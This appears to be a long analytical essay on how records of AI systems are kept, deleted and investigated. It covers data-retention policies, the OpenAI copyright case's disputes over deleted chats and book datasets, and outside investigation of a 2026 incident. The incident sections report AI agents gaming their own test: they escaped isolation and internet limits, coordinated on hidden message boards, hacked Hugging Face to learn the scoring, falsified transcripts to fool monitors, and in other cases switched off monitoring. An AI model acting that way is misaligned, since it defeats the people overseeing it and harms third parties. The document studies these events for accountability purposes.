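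OpenAI took a different approach on 19 August, when it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that eligible business customers could keep zero retention with its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's related requests. For customers with zero retention, the text stays in storage they control. OpenAI receives only a label giving the type and severity of the problem, and its staff cannot read the text even when the software flags it.

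Anthropic soon announced a similar system. According to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers will be able to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and their own staff will receive the warnings. Eligible customers could use zero retention until the system was ready. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstated how complete the change was. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed a 30-day minimum as the default, including for the newly released Fable 5.2, and described the zero-retention option as temporary.

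OpenAI's promise has limits too. In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It may then keep flagged text for its staff to review. In practice the two companies' positions are fairly close. Both think detecting serious misuse requires looking at requests over time, and both are moving the stored text to the customer.

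Neither company designed its system to help outsiders investigate harm months later. Storing logs with the customer would help the customer in a dispute with the developer, who could not delete the evidence. It could hinder a stranger whom the customer's agent had harmed, because the business holding the log would have a reason to get rid of it and the developer might have no copy. The DeepLearning.AI article notes that neither company has addressed whether a court could obtain customer-held logs in a lawsuit against the developer. If OpenAI keeps the warning labels, an investigator might at least learn that its software had flagged something, much as historians know the titles of some burned colonial files.

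### Logging faults and unsearchable archives

In November 2025 OpenAI split a large internal program into smaller services. A missing configuration value stopped one of them from publishing audit logs, which business customers use to see who created an access key, added a user or changed a setting. A second, unrelated fault disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of log entries. According to OpenAI's account of the fault, it discovered the loss only on 19 February 2026, after customers reported it.

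Engineers fixed the main fault in a little over two hours, but they could not recover everything from the previous three months. Microsoft's Azure cloud service had no detailed history of changes to the database, and OpenAI's own systems had not stored a full one. The engineers rebuilt many entries from other data, but they could never recover who had made each change or from what internet address. For some kinds of change, they could restore only the latest version. If a thief had created an access key during those months, the customer might learn that the key existed but not whose account the thief had used.

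OpenAI advised customers to consult their own records, added alerts and began storing the missing details in a second place. There is no sign that it lost the logs deliberately. As with the UK Special Forces server, the loss occurred during a migration, but this time outsiders used the records and noticed that they were missing. If a developer's internal transcripts stopped saving properly, customers could not report the problem because they don't use those records.

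Records can also survive in a form that is too large or awkward to search. Companies commonly compress old logs and move them to cheaper storage, and staff must restore them before searching. Agent software may replace the earlier steps of a long run with a summary so that the run fits in the model's prompt. If the software saves only the summary, an investigator cannot recover the exact commands.

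Even the owners of these archives struggle with their size. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which Claude had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no further incidents of similar severity. Few victims could pay for such a search, and they would have to trust an AI model to read the results. In the Hugging Face investigation, the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. Most of the transcripts were also missing small pieces, often because an agent's isolated workspace had restarted.

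### Retired models

Developers withdraw old models because running them is expensive. Anthropic has said that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Storing the weights is much cheaper. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

In 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives several reasons, including research on past models and the possibility that models have interests. Some Claude models had also taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed the promise and said it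 went beyond anything he had seen from other developers.

The promise ensures that Anthropic can run the old model again, but it doesn't guarantee access for outside investigators. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired that model in January 2026 but left it available to paying users, and to others on request. It has not promised to do the same for every future model. The commitment is also voluntary, and it may not cover the many checkpoints that a developer saves during training. One of Anthropic's four break-ins involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, which was not the released version and was not clearly in significant internal use.

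Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and keeps the transcript. These interviews are unlikely to help much in reconstructing an incident, because a model does not normally remember its past conversations and can only comment on what the interviewers tell it.

### The case for deletion

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and businesses send them confidential contracts. A thief who steals an archive of these conversations can harm many people who had nothing to do with any incident. A court may also demand the archive. A judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted. European data-protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as its purpose requires. Keeping every conversation in case someone later complains would be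 hard to reconcile with that rule. Storage, security and review also cost money.

Keeping logs longer increases the risk roughly in proportion. If traffic is steady, a company that keeps logs for 180 days holds six times as many conversations at any moment as one that keeps them for 30 days, so a theft could expose six times as much. In the earlier illustration, the share of incidents with surviving logs rose by a factor of only about 2.4. A short period is easy to justify for ordinary private chats, which seldom affect anyone except the user.

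Users' privacy does not justify deleting records of the developer's own conduct, such as evaluation results, training settings and release decisions, because these contain little information about users. Similarly, the danger to police informers could justify only some of the destruction of files in Operation Legacy.

Agents are a harder case because their actions can affect people who never agreed to the provider's terms. A developer or customer could delete the full conversation early but keep a shorter record of each outside action, with its time, target and model version. European law lets an organisation refuse a request to erase data it needs for a legal claim, but this does not help a victim whose evidence was deleted before anyone knew there was a claim. Even a short record may contain strangers' personal information. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude downloaded a real company's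 user data in bulk, so the transcript that proves what happened may also contain details about the people harmed.

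## Deleted chat logs and book datasets in the OpenAI copyright case

Once someone sues a company in the United States, the company can no longer delete relevant records on its usual schedule. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train AI models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeated the articles to users. Other news publishers and a group of book authors brought similar cases, which Judge Sidney Stein now hears together in New York. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles most of the disputes about evidence. Two of these disputes concern material that OpenAI deleted, one over conversations between ChatGPT and its users and the other over two collections of pirated books.

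### When the duty to preserve begins

The duty to preserve evidence can begin before anyone sues, for example when a company receives a letter threatening a lawsuit. The company must then impose a litigation hold by telling staff to keep relevant material and suspending any routine process, including automatic deletion, that would destroy it.

Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may act on lost electronic evidence only if a party should have kept it for the lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as barring the party from using related evidence.

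A judge can impose the most severe penalties only after finding that the party intended to keep its opponent from using the information in the lawsuit. Even gross carelessness is not enough. If the judge finds that intent, they may presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party, tell the jury to presume the same, or decide the case against the party.

Rule 37(b) separately covers disobeying a court order. In their motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) cite rulings that allow a judge to punish even negligent disobedience. A specific order to keep records therefore makes losing them easier to punish, because the other side does not have to prove intent.

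### The order to keep deleted chats

Four weeks after suing, the *Times* asked OpenAI in writing to preserve its models' output, including any that repeated training material. OpenAI kept most ChatGPT conversations. But the publishers say it continued to erase temporary chats and chats that users had deleted, and that it destroyed nearly all the logs of traffic from customers' own software.

In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to order OpenAI to keep its output logs. OpenAI replied that it had no technology for preserving only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work. Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep all the logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, according to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025).

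She also raised a hypothetical case, according to *Daily News LP v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), a proposed order in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Someone who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete the conversation to avoid liability. If many people did so, the surviving chats would make the practice look rarer than it was.

On 13 May 2025, more than sixteen months after the *Times* sued, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ..." from then on (Wang, 2025, *Amended Order*). The order could not restore the chats that OpenAI had erased in the meantime.

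OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It said it had kept tens of billions of conversations, so the small number it had destroyed could not add much. It also accused the publishers of speculating about missing chats before they had begun to analyse the surviving ones. Wang rejected these arguments on 16 May in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). A week later OpenAI told the court that keeping chats that users wanted to delete was an "unprecedented" violation of their privacy, as Law360 reported.

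OpenAI's first argument is convincing if the deleted chats resemble the others, but weak if Wang's hypothetical user is common. OpenAI later searched recent logs as part of an exercise to test this, but the result is blacked out in the public version of the publishers' motion. The privacy objection does not depend on the result, because the order overrode the choices of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

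The order lasted about five months. On 9 October 2025, the parties agreed that OpenAI could stop saving chats in this way, with some exceptions (*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025).

### The sample of 20 million chats

The parties argued over how large a sample of chats to use, because nobody could read tens of billions of conversations. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion chats. The publishers later requested 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, about 0.5 per cent of its logs, as "surely more than enough", and the publishers accepted, according to National Law Review.

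In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample by keyword and hand over only the chats that concerned the publishers' work. In a letter the next month, OpenAI (2025) argued that at least 99.99 per cent of the 20 million chats had nothing to do with the case. In its December appeal, OpenAI (2025) said that a disclosure this large could not meet the federal requirement that demands for evidence be proportionate to the needs of a case. It also said that Wang had called users' privacy concerns sincere but then minimised them.

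Wang thought chats without copied articles were relevant too. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. A court can judge that purpose better if it knows what people ordinarily use ChatGPT for. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, and that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence.

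OpenAI says it removed or masked identifying details and stopped the *Times* from copying or printing chats unrelated to the case. The publishers thought OpenAI had removed far too much. The first version, delivered on 15 December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions made with an AI tool. Wang calculated that this was more than a thousand per chat and told OpenAI that it had made the data "unusable". In a letter quoted by MediaPost, the publishers complained that the redactions even covered the addresses of their own websites. OpenAI had described its redactions as "intentionally robust". It supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

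The publishers also say that OpenAI replaced over a million chats in the sample, or 5 per cent, because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at 10 per cent, although these figures add up to nearer 9. They say the changes left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up articles on the web while answering.

OpenAI's duty under Wang's order largely ended in October 2025, so whether the deletions broke the order depends on when they happened. The publishers say the deletions happened while the order was in force. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said there was still an issue about "how and whether my May 13 order was complied with".

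### The 88 million chats and Project Giraffe

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles. She postponed a decision on the sanctions the publishers were already seeking.

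The logs came from Project Giraffe, an internal OpenAI effort to deal with regurgitation, in which a model repeats training text in its output. The publishers say OpenAI's staff had assembled sets of 78 million and 10 million chats and had already removed identifying details from them. The larger set existed by June 2023, six months before the *Times* sued. OpenAI had opposed handing over these chats, arguing that they were unrepresentative and came from the same body of conversations as the sample. In May 2026 it told the publishers that the larger set had been available since April 2025 on a computer it had provided for inspecting training data. They replied that OpenAI had either not realised this or concealed it.

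The publishers' most serious accusation concerns what OpenAI told the court about its ability to search its chat logs. In May 2025 an employee, Vincent Monaco, swore that OpenAI had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content, and that building one would be very costly. Wang later found that OpenAI had obstructed Monaco's first deposition (sworn questioning by the other side's lawyers) and ordered a second. The second took place in April 2026, and the publishers say Monaco admitted in it that OpenAI could search its logs and had already compiled the Giraffe sets.

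OpenAI's lawyers had told Wang that the Giraffe analysis was "trying to answer a different question", though a closely related one. Searching 78 million prepared chats does differ from searching tens of billions in compressed storage, but the publishers had also asked OpenAI to search each month's logs for their content before deleting or compressing the logs. The Giraffe tools suggest that this might have been feasible, and Wang could have weighed the request better if she had known about the tools.

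### The sanctions motion and OpenAI's reply

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for what they called a two-year effort to hide evidence. They alleged that since the first lawsuit OpenAI had deleted billions of chats and compressed tens of billions more on at least 24 occasions, making them unsearchable. They wanted the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million chats and to treat it as established that ChatGPT had reproduced their work substantially and systematically. They also asked the court to tell the jury that OpenAI had deleted billions of logs, and to make the company pay their costs.

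The two figures describe different kinds of loss. OpenAI can decompress a compressed chat at some expense, but it says it cannot restore the deleted ones. Because OpenAI denied that it could search the logs, the publishers infer that it intended to destroy evidence. But the deletions also have an ordinary explanation, since OpenAI was following its users' choices and deletion rules that it applied to everyone. The publishers may therefore find it easier to show that OpenAI disobeyed the May 2025 order than to prove the intent that Rule 37(e) requires for the most severe penalties.

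OpenAI replied in mid-August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. It also argued that the publishers had mischaracterised events and routine practices in a heavily contested case (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

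Each side has accused the other of losing evidence. In November 2024 the publishers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased their search results from a machine provided for inspecting training data. OpenAI says the *Times* had requested the change that caused the loss and only needed to run the searches again. OpenAI also accused the *Times* of secretly deleting logs of its own staff's use of AI tools. The *Times* replied that it had accidentally deleted a limited set of logs and kept the "vast majority" of the relevant ones, according to MLex's *OpenAI 'dramatized' allegations of deleted chat logs, New York Times says* (2025).

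By late November 2026, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which follows the case, had reported no ruling on the sanctions motion. Stein was still receiving arguments on whether he could decide the main claims without a trial. He had given the publishers until 25 November to pursue their claims about ChatGPT's output at this stage, and the last brief was due on 18 December.

OpenAI has used the disputed sample in its defence. In October it told Stein that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats and that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000 chats. If the sample is 0.5 per cent of the logs and represents them fairly, the full set would contain about 4,800 reproductions.

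The replaced chats probably make little difference to this figure. At the rate OpenAI reported, a million chats would contain about one reproduction. Even if the replaced chats had contained ten times as many, restoring them would raise the total only from 24 to about 35. The larger uncertainty comes from temporary chats and chats that users deleted before the sample was drawn. OpenAI had already erased these, so a sample of 120 million would have missed them too.

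Apple also accused OpenAI of destroying evidence in 2026. Until a court examines such an accusation, outsiders have little evidence for it beyond the accusing company's claim.

### Books1 and Books2

OpenAI deleted the book datasets before it released ChatGPT and before any of the authors in the case had sued. According to the authors' brief in *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), the company had downloaded the books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that distributes pirated copies. It called the datasets Books1 and Books2 in public, but LibGen1 and LibGen2 internally. In the summer of 2022, after consulting business staff, in-house lawyers and outside litigation lawyers, it deleted both datasets and everything else it had taken from LibGen. It told the authors about the deletion in March 2024. OpenAI says these are the only training datasets it has ever deleted.

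OpenAI first said that it had deleted the books because of "non-use". *OpenAI Must Share Communications, Testify on Pirated Datasets* (Hershberger, 2025) reported that the company then withdrew this explanation and claimed that all its reasons were privileged. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications about legal advice so that clients can speak frankly to their lawyers, and courts rarely set it aside.

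The reasons for the deletion matter because American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, compared with up to $30,000 in other cases. If OpenAI's staff deleted the books because they knew the copying was illegal, the authors would have strong evidence of wilfulness.

Wang first considered messages that involved no legal advice. On 1 October 2025 she ordered OpenAI to hand over most of the requested Slack messages and emails, some of which discussed the deletion and ways of obtaining more books, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). On 24 November she also ordered OpenAI to disclose its in-house lawyers' communications about the deletion, which she found were probably relevant to wilfulness, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit*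 (2025).

Wang gave two reasons for setting the privilege aside. OpenAI had made "a moving target of its privilege assertions" by stating a reason for the deletion and then calling that reason privileged. It had also put its state of mind in dispute by claiming to have acted in good faith. She wrote, in a passage quoted by Legal Reader, that a jury was entitled to know the basis for that claim. Stein reversed her order in February 2026, so the lawyers' communications remained privileged.

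The authors therefore know where the books came from, roughly when OpenAI deleted them and what kinds of staff it consulted. They can also use the messages that Wang found were not legal advice. But they cannot read what the lawyers said about the deletion or examine the datasets.

The missing explanation also affects whether the deletion counts as spoliation. OpenAI may already have had a duty to keep the books in 2022 if it expected authors to sue, but probably not if it was only clearing out data it no longer used. Its use of litigation lawyers hints that it expected a lawsuit, though a cautious company might consult them about pirated material anyway. A lawyer might also advise a client to stop possessing illegal copies. In that case, the company could delete the files but keep a list of titles, so that authors could still find out whether a particular book had been included.

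In July 2026 the authors said they would file their own spoliation motion over the deleted book datasets. They could pursue the underlying claim without knowing why OpenAI had deleted the datasets. That September, according to the Authors Guild (2026), they asked Stein to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft had infringed their copyrights by pirating books and copying them for training.

### What a lawsuit can recover

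These cases have produced evidence OpenAI would probably never have released voluntarily, including chats, internal messages, sworn testimony and part of its president's journal. OpenAI's opponents sometimes learned what to ask for only from a mention in a document they already had, as the claimants did in the Kenyan torture case against the Foreign Office. For example, the publishers noticed the word "Giraffe" in a list of search terms that OpenAI had attached to an email in June 2024. It took them almost two more years to question a prepared witness about it.

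Few injured people could afford such an effort. Before filing the July motion, the publishers had filed at least fourteen other motions and attended eleven hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences. Lawyers for both sides had also argued over technical claims that only OpenAI's staff could easily check.

If Stein instructs a jury to assume that the deleted chats would have hurt OpenAI, that would compensate the publishers for the lost evidence, but historians would still not know what the chats contained. A settlement could leave even less on the public record. Yvette Joy Liebesman, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row*, said that damaging internal messages could give the authors a "bigger bargaining chip". OpenAI could then pay the authors without a judge ever ruling on why it deleted the books.

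A federal lawsuit also requires a plaintiff with standing, meaning someone who has suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet alleged that OpenAI had removed copyright information from their articles. In November 2024 a judge dismissed their claims because they had not shown specific harm. Someone who suspects harm but needs the company's records to prove it can face the same problem, since a court normally orders disclosure only after a case has begun.

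Even a plaintiff with standing can demand only evidence relevant to the claim. The 20 million chats might show how often ChatGPT gave people dangerous medical advice, but the publishers are suing over copyright, and the court's order gives nobody else access. The cases also don't ensure that the logs will last, because OpenAI's duty to preserve them for the litigation will end when the litigation does.

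## What outsiders could establish about the 2026 Hugging Face break-in

The publishers spent about two years in court before OpenAI gave them a usable sample of its chat logs. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders saw the company's records much sooner. Eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role, three outside researchers were examining the agents' transcripts in its offices at its invitation. Hugging Face had kept its own logs of the attack, and OpenAI published a long technical report. Few AI incidents have left so much evidence, so this one is a good test of how much outsiders can reconstruct.

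The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI started tens of thousands of them from 7 July. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in, and agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions. About 1,200 communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they reached parts of its production systems, took credentials and downloaded private data and code. Most were apparently trying to find out how OpenAI's software scored the test.

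### What Hugging Face learned from its logs

Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July without knowing whose agents had attacked it. From a log of more than 17,000 events, the company worked out the order of the attack, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. It also concluded that AI agents had run the attack from start to finish.

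Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A smaller victim with equally good logs might not have been able to analyse them.

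The log did not identify the attacker's model. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had built for internal use, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face thought the attacker was using either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. The log also could not show that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, because it only listed their commands.

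The two companies connected their investigations by comparing records. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert two days later led OpenAI's staff to files, including Hugging Face credentials, that its agents had stored in an account on another company's service. As the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and heard that they were already cancelled. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

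OpenAI might have discovered the attack later from its agents' transcripts. But without its own logs, Hugging Face would have had to take OpenAI's word for what the agents had done. Its independent records let it publish a technical timeline of the intrusion on 28 July, which Willison, in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), called "extremely detailed".

### The early warnings inside OpenAI

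Hugging Face could see only what happened on its own systems. OpenAI's records go back to the spring, and they show that its staff had several warnings before the attack.

On 12 May an agent in training left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages, asking for a missing file. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By about 26 May an internal team had seen an agent using this first message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

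The agents' traffic knocked the store out of service on 4 July. The next day responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had built a new message board.

OpenAI's responders identified a message board on 27 June, yet OpenAI wrote that the existence of the board and the significance of the messages were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. The responders may not have told the leaders, or the leaders may not have understood what the discovery meant. The on-call staff may have thought some suspicious network traffic was normal in a test of hacking ability. They may also have had no clear rule about whom to tell, or been reluctant to interrupt the work. How responsibility should be divided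 depends on which explanation is correct.

OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response, and said it was still reviewing how it handles such incidents. It did not publish the responders' notes or the messages in which they discussed the alerts, and the outside researchers had agreed not to examine its response. As a result, nobody outside the company can explain why the warnings did not stop the tests.

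### The METR and Redwood investigation

Two of the researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, came from METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and joined under a contract with METR. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, on 29–31 July, 5–6 August and 15–16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

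They had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how far they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question to be added.

OpenAI set the investigation's period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the days after 13 July, when agents gained control of some of OpenAI's own research computers. Its scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

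On their first visit, the researchers started with about 80 transcripts and later received about 200 more. Late on the last day of that visit, they also received a full copy of the message board, with some 1.2 million entries. On the second visit, they tested how complete the transcripts were by picking random messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the agent responsible for only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

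OpenAI then invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search that the researchers could inspect. This time they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages. They estimated that their final set of about 1,300 transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, the set recorded only a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

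This test let outsiders measure how much evidence they lacked, which the historians working on Operation Legacy could seldom do. It was possible because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. But both came from OpenAI, and the test could not detect agents that had never posted to the board. OpenAI also copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the machines running it. Some agents tried to delete or edit messages. The researchers saw none succeed and thought significant changes unlikely, but could not rule them out.

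The transcripts showed the agents' motives, which Hugging Face's logs did not. The researchers had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and it labelled 97 as interested in the scoring system. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task, then carried on. In the whole set, the researchers found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

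The researchers could not read most of this material themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens. So they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It missed a large amount of data in one early chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reviewing, and once failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive.

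Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed any. An unrelated model, such as the one Hugging Face used, could have partly checked the analysis.

Outsiders could not rerun the research model behind the other 95 per cent of the agents to see how often it would attack or what would make it stop, because OpenAI had encrypted the model and moved its checkpoints to restricted storage. This is closure rather than loss, since the company could still let someone run the experiments later.

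Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The researchers suspected that an outside process had shut them down, but could not identify it.

### Falsified transcripts

On their third visit, the researchers found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the set. The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring software would search their transcripts for signs of cheating. In their written reasoning, they often discussed fooling the software and very rarely discussed fooling people. All the false entries the researchers found were small and obvious tests.

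A transcript is good evidence because software records it while the agent works, and the agent should have no control over the result. Similarly, courts trust bank statements because customers cannot edit them. If an agent can falsify entries, its transcript becomes partly its own account of what it did. An investigator then has to corroborate it, much as they would a witness's testimony.

Investigators have a lot to check even if only a small share of transcripts are falsified. If 7 per cent contain a false entry, an investigator who relies on ten transcripts chosen at random has about a 52 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52). The false entries found in this case were trivial, so they probably do not change the overall account of the attack. But a dispute about one agent's action could depend on a single entry. Hugging Face's logs are especially useful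 for checking such an entry because they come from a different company than the transcripts do.

The researchers found only crude falsifications, but good ones would have been harder to find. They thought sophisticated tampering was unlikely because they would have expected to see some intermediate attempts too. The agents also did not alter their written reasoning, which often revealed what they were trying to do. But the automated search missed several cases that the researchers found by other means, so the true share is probably somewhat above 7 per cent.

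OpenAI's account was more reassuring. It said that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts it supplied. OpenAI may have meant that agents never managed to change entries the software had already recorded, which agrees with what the researchers found. Its monitors may also use logs other than those transcripts. The researchers could not ask about the statement before publication because they had not seen OpenAI's report when it and their own came out on 26 August.

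The two reports also differ on what happened to the earlier message board. OpenAI told the researchers that it had switched to a new copy of the software store on 6 July, which erased the board's messages. In its own report, OpenAI said it had preserved the old store's data when it took the store offline on 5 July. Both statements can be true if the messages disappeared from the live system but survive in the saved copy. In that case, a court could still order OpenAI to produce them.

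### Whether the terms were too restrictive

Critics objected that three people with six days could not properly investigate an event of this size. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed on the questions and supplied the evidence. It could also redact anything not already public. The researchers' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts in the public version. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

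The critics also worried that OpenAI could decline to invite METR back after an unwelcome report. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders in, and they acknowledged that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They still stood by their conclusions. Some critics wanted the law to give independent investigators powers like those of the officials who examine air crashes.

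In OpenAI's defence, it gave the researchers unusually deep access, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with raw reasoning that it guards as intellectual property. It let them process the material ten times faster on the last visit than at first. After they pointed out gaps in the evidence, it invited them back twice instead of letting them publish with a warning. Without the third visit, they would not have learned that some transcripts were false. They were also free to say where OpenAI had removed something important, and they stated that it had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

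The return visits largely resolve the complaint about missing evidence, at least for one week in July, but not the complaint about scope. Although the researchers could question OpenAI's staff about the agents, they had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response, so they were not a full forum in Bovens's sense. They could therefore explain the agents' behaviour in detail but say little about the people who had kept the tests running.

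### Anthropic's October 2026 review

Hugging Face detected the break-in with its own security monitoring. Other actions by AI agents are much harder for outsiders to recognise. Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

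In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The police also had an independent copy of the tip, since they had received it. But a false tip from an AI agent can look much like one from a person, so they had little reason to investigate its source. They could use their copy to help check Anthropic's account only after the company told them what to look for. If a detective had taken the tip seriously in July, two months would have been long enough to waste police time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

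### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta argues that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers the community. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he describes.

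OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. But publishing carries a legal risk. Bonta drew on the company's own disclosures, including its October announcement that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Other developers may decide that it is safer to disclose less.

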